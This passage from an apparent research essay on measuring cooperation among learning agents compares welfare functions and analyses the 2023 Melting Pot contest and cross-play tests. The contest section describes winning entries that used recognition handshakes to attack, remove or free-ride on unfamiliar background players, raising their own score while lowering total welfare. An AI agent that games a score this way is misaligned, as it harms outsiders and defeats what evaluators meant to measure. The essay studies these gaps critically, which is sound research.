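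Scoring this group on peace alone would have favoured the agents that were depleting the orchard. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. But the total alone would also have been misleading, since it would not have shown that the recovery depended on players shooting each other.

### Four players and three policies

Suppose four people play Clean Up and can choose between three ways of organising the work. The numbers are invented.

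| | A: fixed cleaners | B: strict rotation | C: partial rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0, 0, 12, 12 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Sum | **24** | 20 | 23 |
| Minimum | 0 | **5** | 3 |
| Nash product | 0 | 625 | **864** |
| Equality | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.84 |

Under policy A, two players clean all the time and never eat, while the other two never leave the field. This arrangement produces the most apples because nobody wastes time walking back and forth. Under B, the players take turns and all clean for the same amount of time, but switching places reduces the group's total by four apples. Under C, players also take turns, but unequally. One cleans more than its share and gets 3 apples, while another rarely cleans and gets 8.

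The sum ranks A above C by one apple, even though two players get nothing under A. The minimum ranks B above C, although three of the four players would be better off under C. I don't think either result shows that the formula is wrong, but a tester who finds one of them unacceptable has a reason to choose a different formula.

A single parameter can connect all three welfare functions. The α-fair welfare function is

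$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{(R^i)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

with $\sum_i \log R^i$ in its place when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the sum, at $\alpha = 1$ it ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the minimum. In the example, A wins only while $\alpha$ is below about 0.06. C wins from there up to about 2.1, and B wins beyond that. So A needs a tester with almost no concern for distribution, whereas C survives a fairly wide range of views.

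For teams with a shared reward, the choice doesn't matter, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes.

The choice can also matter little in simple games with conflicting interests. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on two-player games where each player chooses between two moves, compares the sum, the minimum and the Nash product of the players' payoffs. These measures mostly ranked the same outcome best, so the paper's main results use only the sum. An exception was Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome is that neither does. Suppose both players get 3 if both give way, but if only one does, that player gets 2 and the other gets 4. The sum is 6 in both cases, while the minimum and the product are higher when both give way.

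### Changing the agents' reward

If a welfare function is going to shape what agents do, their behaviour should change when the objective does. An early test of this came from Hughes and colleagues. Besides the penalty for being ahead, or guilt, their full formula subtracts a penalty for being behind, or envy:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0)$$

Here $e_i$ is again the fading total of recent rewards. The weight $\alpha_i$ (unrelated to α-fairness) sets the strength of envy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of guilt. Of the values the researchers tried, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt gave the strongest results. Each agent still pursues its own score, so this is not a welfare function, but that score now depends on how the group divides its rewards.

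The guilt and envy penalties worked in different games. Guilt led agents to clean the river in Clean Up, where a guilty agent can quickly reduce its penalty by making more apples for others. The agents didn't strictly rotate, though, and two of the five kept cleaning. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, because fining a lazy player doesn't remove any waste. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could protect the orchard by fining others.

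When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that behaviour depends on the timing of the signal as well as on the objective. An agent that overharvests normally suffers the consequences much later, when it can't easily connect them to its actions. Guilt and envy arrive immediately, so part of their effect comes from making that connection easier to learn. A different welfare function that is equally sensible in theory might have no effect if its signal reaches agents too late.

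### Tax policy under two objectives

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest early experiment in changing the welfare function itself. In its simulated economy, four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. Workers differed in building skill, so a house earned some 10 coins and others up to 30. A separate learning agent, the planner, set income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. Each worker learned to maximise its own utility, which rises with money and falls with labour, while the planner learned to maximise social welfare.

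Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two versions of social welfare. One was total income multiplied by equality, with the Gini coefficient rescaled so that equality can reach 0. The other, which they call utilitarian, was an average of the agents' utilities weighted in inverse proportion to income, which is quite different from a plain sum. If utility were just the return, this average would be the harmonic mean, which ranks C narrowly ahead of B in the Clean Up example (5.05 against 5) and A last. Income times equality is highest for B. Two studies can therefore both report utilitarian welfare and reach different conclusions about which policy is best.

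The learned taxes did better on both objectives than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four agents, they improved the weighted average of utilities by over 8% and the product of income and equality by over 12%. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

With four agents, the planner learned similar tax schedules under both objectives. With ten, the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the planner was trained to maximize income times equality. The choice of objective also changed the ranking of taxes that were not learned. The Saez tax always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on the weighted average of utilities, but the federal tax often scored higher on income times equality, especially with ten agents.

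A planner that maximized only total income would have abolished taxes, because the untaxed economy was always the most productive, though also the least equal. In the first version of *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned tax raised equality by 47% compared with no tax and cut productivity by 11%. The product of equality and productivity therefore rose by about 31%, so the policy is a large improvement by that measure but a clear loss by total income.

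The workers adapted as well. High earners learned to shift income between tax years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. When the tax rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, which reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents even though they earned too little to fall into that bracket. Taxing the rich more therefore doesn't necessarily increase welfare, even when the welfare function gives more weight to the poor.

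These economies were tiny, and the researchers warn against applying the results to real ones. They also had no intuitive explanation for the rates the planner chose. Later work has used a language model as the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, again including Saez's, by improving equality with little loss of productivity.

### Recent evidence from Clean Up

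Newer studies suggest that agents don't always have to produce less to share more evenly. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Lemlouma (2026) trained agents on α-fair objectives in Clean Up and Harvest. Their method weights each agent's interests based on its expected return, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weight depends on that return. They report that the α-fair versions outperformed the standard algorithms even on the sum of returns.

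Agents trained to maximise the sum may not achieve the highest sum, because training doesn't reliably find the best policy. In Clean Up, a group may settle into an arrangement with a few permanent cleaners and never discover anything better. An objective that gives extra weight to the cleaners' welfare could move the group out of that arrangement. This explanation is a guess.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) instead used welfare functions to choose among agents after training. It compared many kinds of learner with social motives, only some of which had access to the other players' true rewards. In five-player Clean Up, the learners selected by collective return harvested 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65. Those selected by Nash welfare harvested 1,353 apples, about 4% fewer, but divided them very differently, with a Nash welfare of 270.

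Even that small loss may not be real. The method with the highest collective return gave agents a social value orientation, meaning a preferred ratio between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others. Among the settings of that method, the one with the best Nash welfare harvested more apples in new training runs than the one with the best collective return, 1,710 against 1,405. The uncertainties were 499 and 316, so the order could easily be chance. The setting with the best Nash welfare also left one agent with nothing, which would make a plain Nash product zero. The study adds an offset of 5 to its formula, so a zero for one agent does not make the whole score zero.

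Escape Room, another of the study's games, had a clearer trade-off. With seven agents, the setting chosen by Nash welfare reached 72% of the best possible total. Another setting produced more but left the poorest agent with a loss.

### Normative disagreement

All these experiments apply one welfare function to the whole group. In practice, different companies may train agents separately and choose different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when such agents meet. Their simplest example is a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, with lopsided payoffs:

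| | Partner: Bach | Partner: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher sum of payoffs, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. If the players toss a coin to choose the concert, their expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. Each welfare function therefore leads to a different choice, and each choice rests on a defensible principle. If one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get 0, although both are trying to cooperate.

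Not every demand can be justified this way. No welfare function that treats the players alike would recommend payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, because the total, the lowest payoff and the equality are all worse. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" only for agents that independent developers have trained on inconsistent welfare functions.

The researchers tested learning agents that used a form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learns one policy that maximises a given welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner departs from the first policy. Some agents were trained to maximise the sum of payoffs, and others to maximise the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The researchers then paired agents with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners from separate training runs (cross-play).

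In the Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin-collecting game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the concert game and a new version of the coin game, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play, and agents with different welfare functions did much worse.

In the new coin game, some coins require both players to step on them together. These maximise the sum of rewards but benefit one player more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other coins, so an agent that values equality will sometimes let the disadvantaged player take one. A pair earned full marks for doing as well as possible by either standard. Pairs trained to maximise the sum scored 0.82, and pairs trained to avoid inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair, with one agent of each kind, scored 0.12. With the roles reversed, a mixed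 pair seems to have scored 0.92, so the disagreement greatly lowered the score only when the agents had particular roles. A likely reason is that agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

A second learning method, which anticipates how the partner will learn, had no explicit welfare function. Separate runs in the concert game still settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs failed to cooperate with each other. Developers can therefore create this problem without choosing a welfare function.

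Stastny and colleagues' remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions. When its partner appears to be following a different one, it switches at random to another on its list instead of punishing the partner. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the inequality-averse agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other agent flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever rule an inflexible partner prefers. Each developer would therefore rather the other's agent be the flexible one. The experiments also assume that each agent knows its partner's rewards, which is a demanding assumption for agents built by rival companies.

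### Can anyone compare the agents' utilities?

Most of these formulas face an older objection. A utility function represents somebody's preferences, and multiplying all its numbers by ten gives a function that represents the same preferences. So there may be no fact about whether one player's 5 is more than another's 3, in which case their sum would be meaningless.

The objection matters in the Clean Up example. Suppose we measure the first player's utility in units a tenth of the size, so that its returns under policies A, B and C become 0, 50 and 30. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the sum is now highest under B instead of A, and the minimum is highest under C instead of B. The product is still highest under C.

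One reply is to use a welfare function that doesn't depend on the units. Stastny and colleagues list two: the Nash product with disagreement values subtracted, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained. Maximizing the Nash product can leave a player worse off when the available payoffs improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's choice between two outcomes can depend on a third outcome that isn't chosen. Any measure that ignores units also leaves out how much more the result matters to one player than to the other, even when one player's life depends on it and the other has almost nothing at stake.

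Another reply is that testers are adding apples, not utilities, and the designer made each apple worth 1 to every player. I find this convincing for Clean Up, except that returns leave out effort. Five apples count the same after a day of cleaning as after a day in the field. Zheng and colleagues did subtract a penalty for labour, but they gave all agents the same utility function, so they assumed that utilities were comparable instead of showing it.

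The apple reply no longer works once agents act for people. If one software agent negotiates over a family's rent and another over a fund's quarterly profit, no designer has fixed what a point is worth to each, so somebody has to decide. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, lists a weighted sum as a common choice of welfare function. The weights in such a sum are exchange rates between the parties. Philosophers can dispute whether correct rates exist, but a tester who publishes the rates at least lets the family see how its rent was counted, which it couldn't do if they were hidden in the units of the reward.

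### What researchers report

In their 2023 review, Du and colleagues found that all the methods they covered for mixed-motive games reported the collective return, usually with other measures of cooperation. A few of these measures, such as equality and sustainability, appeared in several papers. Otherwise, they found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and most measures were subjective or specific to a task.

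Some studies measured how much agents used a new mechanism, such as how often they gave each other gifts. Others measured how much waste agents cleaned up, or the share of coins they collected in their own colour. These numbers can be useful for understanding one experiment, but nobody can use them to compare a gift-giving agent with a river-cleaning one. Du and colleagues call for a set of generally applicable measures. Tests still use different ones. The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest averaged returns, while Welfare Diplomacy, a board-game test for language models, uses Nash welfare.

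Researchers could make much of the disagreement harmless by publishing every player's return in every episode, so that anyone could calculate the sum, product, minimum or equality. Calculating sustainability and peace would also require a record of when players collected rewards and when they were out of the game.

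## Scoring agents by their own returns: the 2023 Melting Pot contest

The sum, the Nash product and the minimum all need every player's return, but a tester can instead count only what the agents under test earn. The clearest evidence of how this affects a test comes from a contest that researchers at MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation organised for NeurIPS 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. Instead of training its agents, the highest-scoring team wrote their rules by hand, including rules for recognising teammates and attacking other players.

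### Four games and unfamiliar partners

Each test in Melting Pot, called a scenario, combines a substrate with background agents. The substrate is the game world and its rules, without the players. The background agents are co-players that the tester supplies, and the agents under test, or focal agents, take the remaining places. Contestants could train on the substrates as much as they liked, so the final test measured how their agents cope with background agents they had not encountered before.

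It used four substrates:

| Substrate | Players | How players earn | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meet another player for a payoff | Collecting "defect" tokens |
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples, which grow only if the river is clean enough | Leaving the cleaning to others |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eat berries, worth 2 in the player's favourite colour and 1 in any other | Eating while others replant |
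| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls by painting them | Invading a neighbour's room |

In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry ripens faster when there are more berries of its colour. An episode starts with equal numbers of red, green and blue berries, so if the players replant everything in one colour, each berry ripens three times as fast. But half the players prefer red and half prefer green, and replanting takes time that a player could spend eating.

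The rules of Territory, which *Melting Pot 2.0* describes in detail, matter most for what happened later. Each player starts in its own room. A player earns about 0.01 per step for each painted wall it holds, so a wall taken early and kept adds reward for the rest of the episode. Two hits from a player's beam destroy a wall permanently or remove another player for the rest of the episode, and anyone can then claim the removed player's walls. In Clean Up, removal is only temporary.

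Most scenarios were in either resident mode, where the focal agents outnumbered the background agents, or visitor mode, where they were the minority. By design, contestants didn't know in advance how many of their agents would play. One agent that takes too much from a shared resource may do little damage, but a group of them can ruin it.

The background agents were neural networks that the designers had trained to play particular parts, such as cleaning the river only when others were cleaning. During the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios, with up to two submissions a day. For the next ten days, teams also received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could still change their agents. In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three of their entries, and the organisers ran these on 51 held-out scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. The 12 hidden scenarios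 were among those 51, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test.

### The definition and the score

The organisers adopted the working definition of cooperative intelligence, under which an agent has to promote social welfare as well as reach its own goals. They measured social welfare, $w$, as the sum of all players' returns. They acknowledged that the Nash product and the minimum also have merits, but chose the sum for simplicity.

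The score used a different quantity, the per-capita focal return. In a scenario $S$ with $m$ focal agents, this is

$$\bar R(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{focal}} R^i$$

A submission $F$ supplies a group of agents, $F(M)$, for each substrate $M$. Its cooperative intelligence is the average per-capita return of those agents over the chosen scenarios:

$$CI(F) = \int \bar R\big(F(M) \mid S\big)\, dP(S)$$

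Here $P$ sets how much each scenario counts.

Raw returns in Territory and Clean Up are on different scales, so the organisers rescaled them. According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, the worst of the earlier baseline agents in each scenario got 0 and the best got 1. The organisers then averaged the scores within each substrate and across the four substrates. A team that beat the best baseline could score above 1, and eight of the 23 finalists did so overall.

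Social welfare, $w$, does not appear in $CI(F)$. The organisers considered it when choosing scenarios, restricting the contest to those in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The score did not depend on how well the background agents did during play.

### "Can" and "only by"

Careful scenario design could have made up for this. If agents could do well only by cooperating, a high return would prove cooperation, and nobody would need to measure welfare separately. In its call for entries, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to get a high return. But the condition the organisers set guaranteed only that an agent could do well by cooperating. It didn't rule out doing even better by other means.

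In a made-up example, two focal agents and one background agent share some land. If they divide it peacefully, each earns 5. If the focal agents remove the background agent early and split its share, they earn 7 each.

| | Returns | Per-capita focal return | Background return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the land | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | **15** |
| Remove the third player | 7, 7, 0 | **7** | 0 | 14 |

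This scenario meets the organisers' condition, because the focal agents can earn a respectable 5 each while the group does as well as it can. But removing the third player wins on the contest score, 7 against 5, although it lowers total welfare from 15 to 14. (The total falls because fighting takes time and destroys walls.)

More generally, suppose an attack raises the return of each of $m$ focal agents by $g$ and lowers the return of each of $n$ background agents by $b$. The score rises whenever $g$ is above zero, but total welfare falls whenever $nb$ is greater than $mg$. In the example above, $nb$ is 5 and $mg$ is 4. The mismatch can be much larger in visitor mode, where a single focal agent among eight others could raise its score by 1 while lowering each of their returns by 1, leaving the group 7 worse off.

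Scoring by total welfare would have prevented some of these attacks, but not all of them. If the two focal agents had earned 8 each after removing the third, the total would have been 16, which would also have favoured the attack. The minimum and the Nash product would still have been 0.

The public scenarios contained gaps of this kind, and *Melting Pot 2.0* had documented them a year before the contest. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a lone focal agent joins seven players who cooperate unconditionally, and it gets the highest possible reward by always defecting. With the usual payoffs, defecting earns it 5 per meeting instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. In one Clean Up scenario, the background agents start cleaning when enough others do and then keep one another cleaning, so the focal agents can help once and eat for the rest of the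 episode.

Other scenarios did satisfy the stricter condition. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the seven background players cooperate until somebody defects on them and then defect for the rest of the episode, so a visitor can do well only by cooperating.

### Why resident mode was supposed to help

The organisers had reason to expect exploiters to struggle overall, even where a single scenario rewarded them, because the same group of agents had to play in both modes, and in resident mode exploiters mostly meet each other.

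In one simplified Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a focal agent visits unconditional cooperators. In another, almost all of its partners are other focal agents.

| Policy | Visiting cooperators | Among its own kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate only with its own kind | 5 | 3 | **4** |

An agent that always defects gains 2 points in the first scenario and loses 2 in the second, so exploiting others no longer raises its total score. With a few more scenarios in which partners retaliate, the cooperator scores higher than the defector. The exception is an agent that can distinguish copies of itself from other agents, because it can defect against the others without its copies defecting against it.

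MeltingTeam, one of the top teams, described this policy as the ideal strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the team, which trained its agents by reinforcement learning, found it too difficult to distinguish focal from background agents by sight. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone instead, because this generally gave a higher focal return across the scenarios than always defecting. So in this substrate, the contest score encouraged broad cooperation as long as agents couldn't tell the two groups apart.

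### Recognition signals and what won

A recognition signal, or handshake, is a fixed pattern of moves that agents use to identify their own kind. The contest offered no channel for messages, but agents could see what others did. All the focal agents in an episode came from the same submission, so its designers could choose a signal beforehand that the background agents had no way to recognize.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate policy for each substrate. In Territory, its agents began by turning and firing their paint beams in a preset sequence, and they treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player. Agents that came into view later had to fire a paint beam as a greeting. Any agent that fired it more than eight times was also treated as a background player, since there were only eight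 other players to greet.

The agents then claimed walls that were free or belonged to strangers, but not those of their teammates. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach other rooms. When a background player was within reach, they tried to get it into range of their removal beam while staying out of range of its beam. They also tracked when it had last fired, to exploit the delay before its next shot.

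In Clean Up, the same team's agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples for the rest of the episode. The cleaners left for the orchard if they found no more dirt. One also left if it saw at least two other players in the water, and the other if it saw at least three. Leaving when others are in the water saves effort if teammates are already cleaning, but it also leaves the work to any background agents that will do it.

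The Marlshmallows policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma had no recognition signal. Its agents preferred "defect" tokens and approached the nearest player once they had at least two of a kind. They did badly in this substrate, as expected of defectors who often met each other, but the team's results in other substrates more than offset this.

Other leading entries used similar methods. In Clean Up, the rule-based agents of a team called monkey_king also formed a line, then counted their teammates and divided the work. With three focal agents, for example, one cleaned and two ate. In Territory, these agents at first defended their own rooms, but after step 200 they broke into the room above if most of its walls were unclaimed and attacked whoever was there.

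A third team, rookie, combined neural networks with some hand-written strategies. Its agents began Territory by painting only the middle of the surrounding walls so they could recognise each other before taking land from other players. For Allelopathic Harvest, the team planned to mark its agents as members by turning them blue, an unpopular colour. On the last day, the team discovered that it had confused the codes for red and blue, and it did poorly in that substrate.

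Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the entries and described one Territory episode that closely resembles the land-sharing example. Two focal agents worked together to kill the only background agent, then shared the territory.

In one Clean Up episode, the background agents would clean the river once a focal agent started. The focal agents lined up to recognise each other, got the cleaning going, and then switched to eating apples. The organisers don't consider this necessarily antisocial. If the background agents still get plenty of apples, everyone may be better off than with a dirty river, although the group depends on some players doing work that others avoid. The sum of the players' returns could then be high while the lowest individual return is quite low.

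A recognition signal needn't cause harm by itself. The agents in monkey_king's line used it to divide the work, which is useful when players have to coordinate without talking. Agents cause harm when they target everyone who fails to give the signal, which outside the contest would include every person who had never heard of the signal.

### The returns of everyone else

The organisers also looked at how much the background agents earned when playing alongside each team's focal agents. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns. Trivedi and colleagues found this pattern particularly severe among hand-written policies, compared with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

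The difference probably has more to do with how the two kinds of entry were developed than with any tendency of neural networks to do less harm. People who write rules can read the scoring formula, see that background agents' returns don't count, and look for a way to identify those agents. They can then watch where their policy loses points and change the relevant line. An agent that learns mostly among copies of itself may never encounter the unfamiliar agents whose losses wouldn't affect its score. Learning agents can also learn to do harm if designers reward it directly. A team called Tess-v1 gave its learning agents an extra reward of 1 for killing another player in Territory, more than the 0.75 for capturing a wall.

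The comparison includes few entries, and some combined hand-written rules with learning. A low background return also doesn't always mean that focal agents behaved badly. One public Territory scenario has eight focal agents and a bot the designers trained to be very aggressive. Defending a room against this bot and defecting against players who always defect both reduce the background return, but few people would call either antisocial. Conversely, another Territory scenario includes a bot that does nothing and earns nothing, so killing it leaves the background return at 0.

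Even with these limitations, background return was the obvious missing measure. If $\bar B$ is the average return of the $n$ background agents, total welfare follows at once:

$$w = m\bar R + n\bar B$$

In the land-sharing example, this gives $2 \times 7 + 1 \times 0 = 14$. Reporting one more number per scenario would therefore have let readers calculate the welfare function, which the organisers defined but left out of the score. Reporting $\bar B$ separately is more informative than reporting only $w$, because readers can also see attacks that raise the total.

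Background return can't replace the focal return. An agent that hands over everything it has would score very well on background return alone. Comparing it with a reference agent on both returns would reveal this. Scenarios with aggressors would need separate treatment, since a good defence should reduce an aggressor's return.

*Melting Pot 2.0* had already proposed background return as a secondary measure, to detect harmful side effects and possibly to indicate how agents might affect people. It also suggested measuring inequality among the background agents. Its designers kept focal return as the main score because they wanted a clear number for comparing learning algorithms across the whole suite. Total return wouldn't have worked for that purpose, because it is always zero in the suite's zero-sum games. That objection holds for the full suite but not for the contest, since none of the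 contest's four substrates is zero-sum.

Results from the first version of the suite also show why the focal return alone can be hard to interpret. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compares ordinary learning agents with "prosocial" ones, which share rewards during training. In Allelopathic Harvest, the prosocial version of one algorithm earned more than the ordinary version when playing among its own kind, 92 against 61. In one scenario with unfamiliar partners, the prosocial version earned 39 and the ordinary version earned 140. Focal returns alone can't show whether the prosocial agents adapted badly to strangers or left more berries for them.

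Despite its faults, the score measured something relevant to cooperation. In Clean Up, a focal group that shares the river with free riders will get few apples unless some of its members clean. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that only the prosocial versions of its baseline algorithms learned policies for Clean Up that were significantly better than random. A high score there can therefore show that a group has solved a real problem among its own members, but not whether it treats outsiders well.

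### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. The first was that hand-written policies had overfitted to the focal return more than learned ones. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement learning entries wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and they hadn't planned for hand-written ones.

The organisers also concluded that ranking teams separately on each substrate would have made it harder to win by excelling in only a few. The top two teams had done very well in some substrates and very badly in others, which is possible when scores with no upper limit are averaged. In an invented example, a team that scores 2.5 in two substrates and 0.2 in two others averages 1.35, ahead of a team that scores 1.1 in all four. The organisers suspected that the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones, which let teams prepare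 for them too closely, and they recommended more variety.

Their third lesson was to use several measures of social welfare, which would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. Only this lesson directly addresses the land-sharing example. If hand-written policies were banned, any learning agent that discovered the attack would still gain just as much from it, and if Territory were ranked separately, the attackers would still come first there.

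A plain average can depend heavily on a few unusual episodes, so the organisers recalculated the scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The teams finished in the same order, although the gaps between them were smaller. The confidence intervals around the original scores overlapped very little, which also supports the original ranking.

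This is good evidence that the leading teams weren't just lucky. It doesn't weaken the criticism of the score, because the interquartile mean still uses only focal returns. If two agents remove the third player in every episode and earn 7 each time, their mean and interquartile mean are both 7. The check also averaged over episodes, so it didn't test whether the ranking depended on exceptional results in one or two substrates.

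The contest therefore gave a fairly reliable ranking of how well each team's agents did for themselves. Trivedi and colleagues write in their abstract that Melting Pot "measures cooperative intelligence", but by their own definition that would require evidence about welfare, and the background returns often conflicted with the ranking. A later reanalysis, *Beyond the high score*, found that higher-scoring entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not require prosocial behavior.

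Re-ranking the same entries by total welfare couldn't show who would have won under a different scoring rule, because the teams had spent weeks submitting agents and seeing only how much those agents earned. If the leaderboard had also reported how the other players did, some teams would have built different agents.

### Changes in the next contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor in 2024, with language-model agents on the Concordia platform. Smith and colleagues replaced the focal return with their score for mutual gains, and tried to design scenarios that meet the "only by" condition. The final evaluation also matched the leading entries with one another, so their co-players were no longer only the organisers' bots. Overfitting remained a concern because several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development scenarios than in the final ones.

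## Choosing the partners an agent is tested with

The choice of partners can determine an agent's rank even when no player has a reason to cheat. This is easiest to see in common-interest games, where the shared reward is the score. If an agent scores 24 with one partner and 3 with another, either the second partner is a worse player or the agent and that partner don't understand each other.

Researchers use four kinds of partner in these games:

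- In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with.
- In cross-play, it plays with agents from separate training runs. Often the runs differ only in their random seed, which fixes the chance events during training.
- A tester can supply a fixed set of unfamiliar agents, as the Melting Pot organisers did. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs its agents with 40 others in the card game Hanabi.
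- The agent can play with people, or with programs that imitate people.

For two-player games, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of agents $A$ and $B$ as

$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected shared return and $A_1$ means agent $A$ in the first seat. The self-play score of $A$ is simply $J(A_1, A_2)$. Researchers average both scores over many agents. If the self-play average is much higher, the agents probably rely on arbitrary conventions that only their training partners know.

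### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

In self-play, the learner controls both players, so it can settle on any lever that pays 1.0 and always match itself. A second agent, trained separately, has no reason to settle on the same lever, so the two match about one time in nine and average a payoff of 0.11. Only the 0.9 lever can be singled out by its payoff, so two agents that look for a lever any stranger could identify will both choose it.

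| Agent | With a copy | With a separately trained agent of its own kind | With an agent of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a 1.0 lever | **1.0** | 0.11 | 0 |
| Picks the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0 |

A self-play test therefore ranks the wrong agent first if the goal is to find one that works with strangers. Ordinary training won't find the right agent either, because a method that maximises the self-play score could choose any lever except the 0.9 one.

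With a fixed set of partners, an agent's average score depends on the mix. Suppose a share $p$ of the partners come from self-play and the rest choose the 0.9 lever. An agent with a randomly chosen 1.0 lever averages $p/9$, while one that picks the 0.9 lever averages $0.9(1-p)$. The 0.9 lever is the better choice unless self-play agents make up more than 89% of the set. But a developer who can study the set in advance can choose the lever that suits those particular partners. If all ten come from self-play and four of them happen to pull the same lever, pulling that lever scores 0.4 on the test but only about 0.11 with new self-play agents.

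Hu and colleagues designed a training method for cross-play, called Other-Play. An agent trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under different names:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. It can swap the names of the nine levers worth 1.0, so an agent that pulls one of them is paired with a copy that may pull any of the nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its name under every relabelling, so training settles on it. Hu and colleagues prove that if all designers adopt Other-Play, no designer can do better by being the only one to switch to another learning rule, and no other stable agreement of this kind gives a higher payoff.

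The proof assumes that the levers have no labels. Real levers have positions and colours, and people use such features to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, although meeting there is no better than meeting elsewhere.

### Hanabi

The same difficulty arises in Hanabi, a much larger game. Players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. As *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) explains, each player sees the others' cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight information tokens on a hint about the colour or rank of a teammate's cards. Playing a wrong card costs one of three lives. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content, which works only if both players interpret them the same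 way.

Hu and colleagues compared four versions of a strong learning method, training 12 agents with each. The agents in each group differed in their random seeds and, in some cases, their network designs. Some versions also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
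| With card prediction | **24.09** | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | **22.07** |

The methods' cross-play scores range over almost 20 points, but their self-play scores differ by at most 0.16, so self-play alone would have given no reason to prefer the last method to the first. Card prediction raised cross-play scores even without Other-Play. Hu and colleagues attribute this increase to agents acting on information they could see in the game.

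Two agents trained by the base method had incompatible conventions. One used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the other took that hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-Play shuffles the colours, which removes conventions tied to a particular colour, but it can't remove all conventions. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean that its partner should play the fifth card.

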